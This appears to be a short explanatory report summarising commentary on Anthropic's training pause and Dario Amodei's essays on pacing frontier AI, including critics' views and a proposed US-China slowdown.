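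UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to competition and investors' demands for new models. This explanation is plausible and fits the prediction that companies will find it hard to keep slow human steps. But Anthropic accepted some delay without requiring its rivals to do the same, so competition hasn't stopped it from slowing down. Amodei describes the measures as experiments that could become stricter, but they could also end.

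Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. Anthropic told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. The post accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to restart training, and where safety research ends and capability research begins.

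Others think the slowdown is far too small. Amodei says stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this assumes good engineering and moderate caution will be enough. Good practice solves most problems with today's systems, but that is weak evidence that it will work on systems people no longer understand well enough to check.

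In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. He thinks the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. In September, President Trump and China's President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
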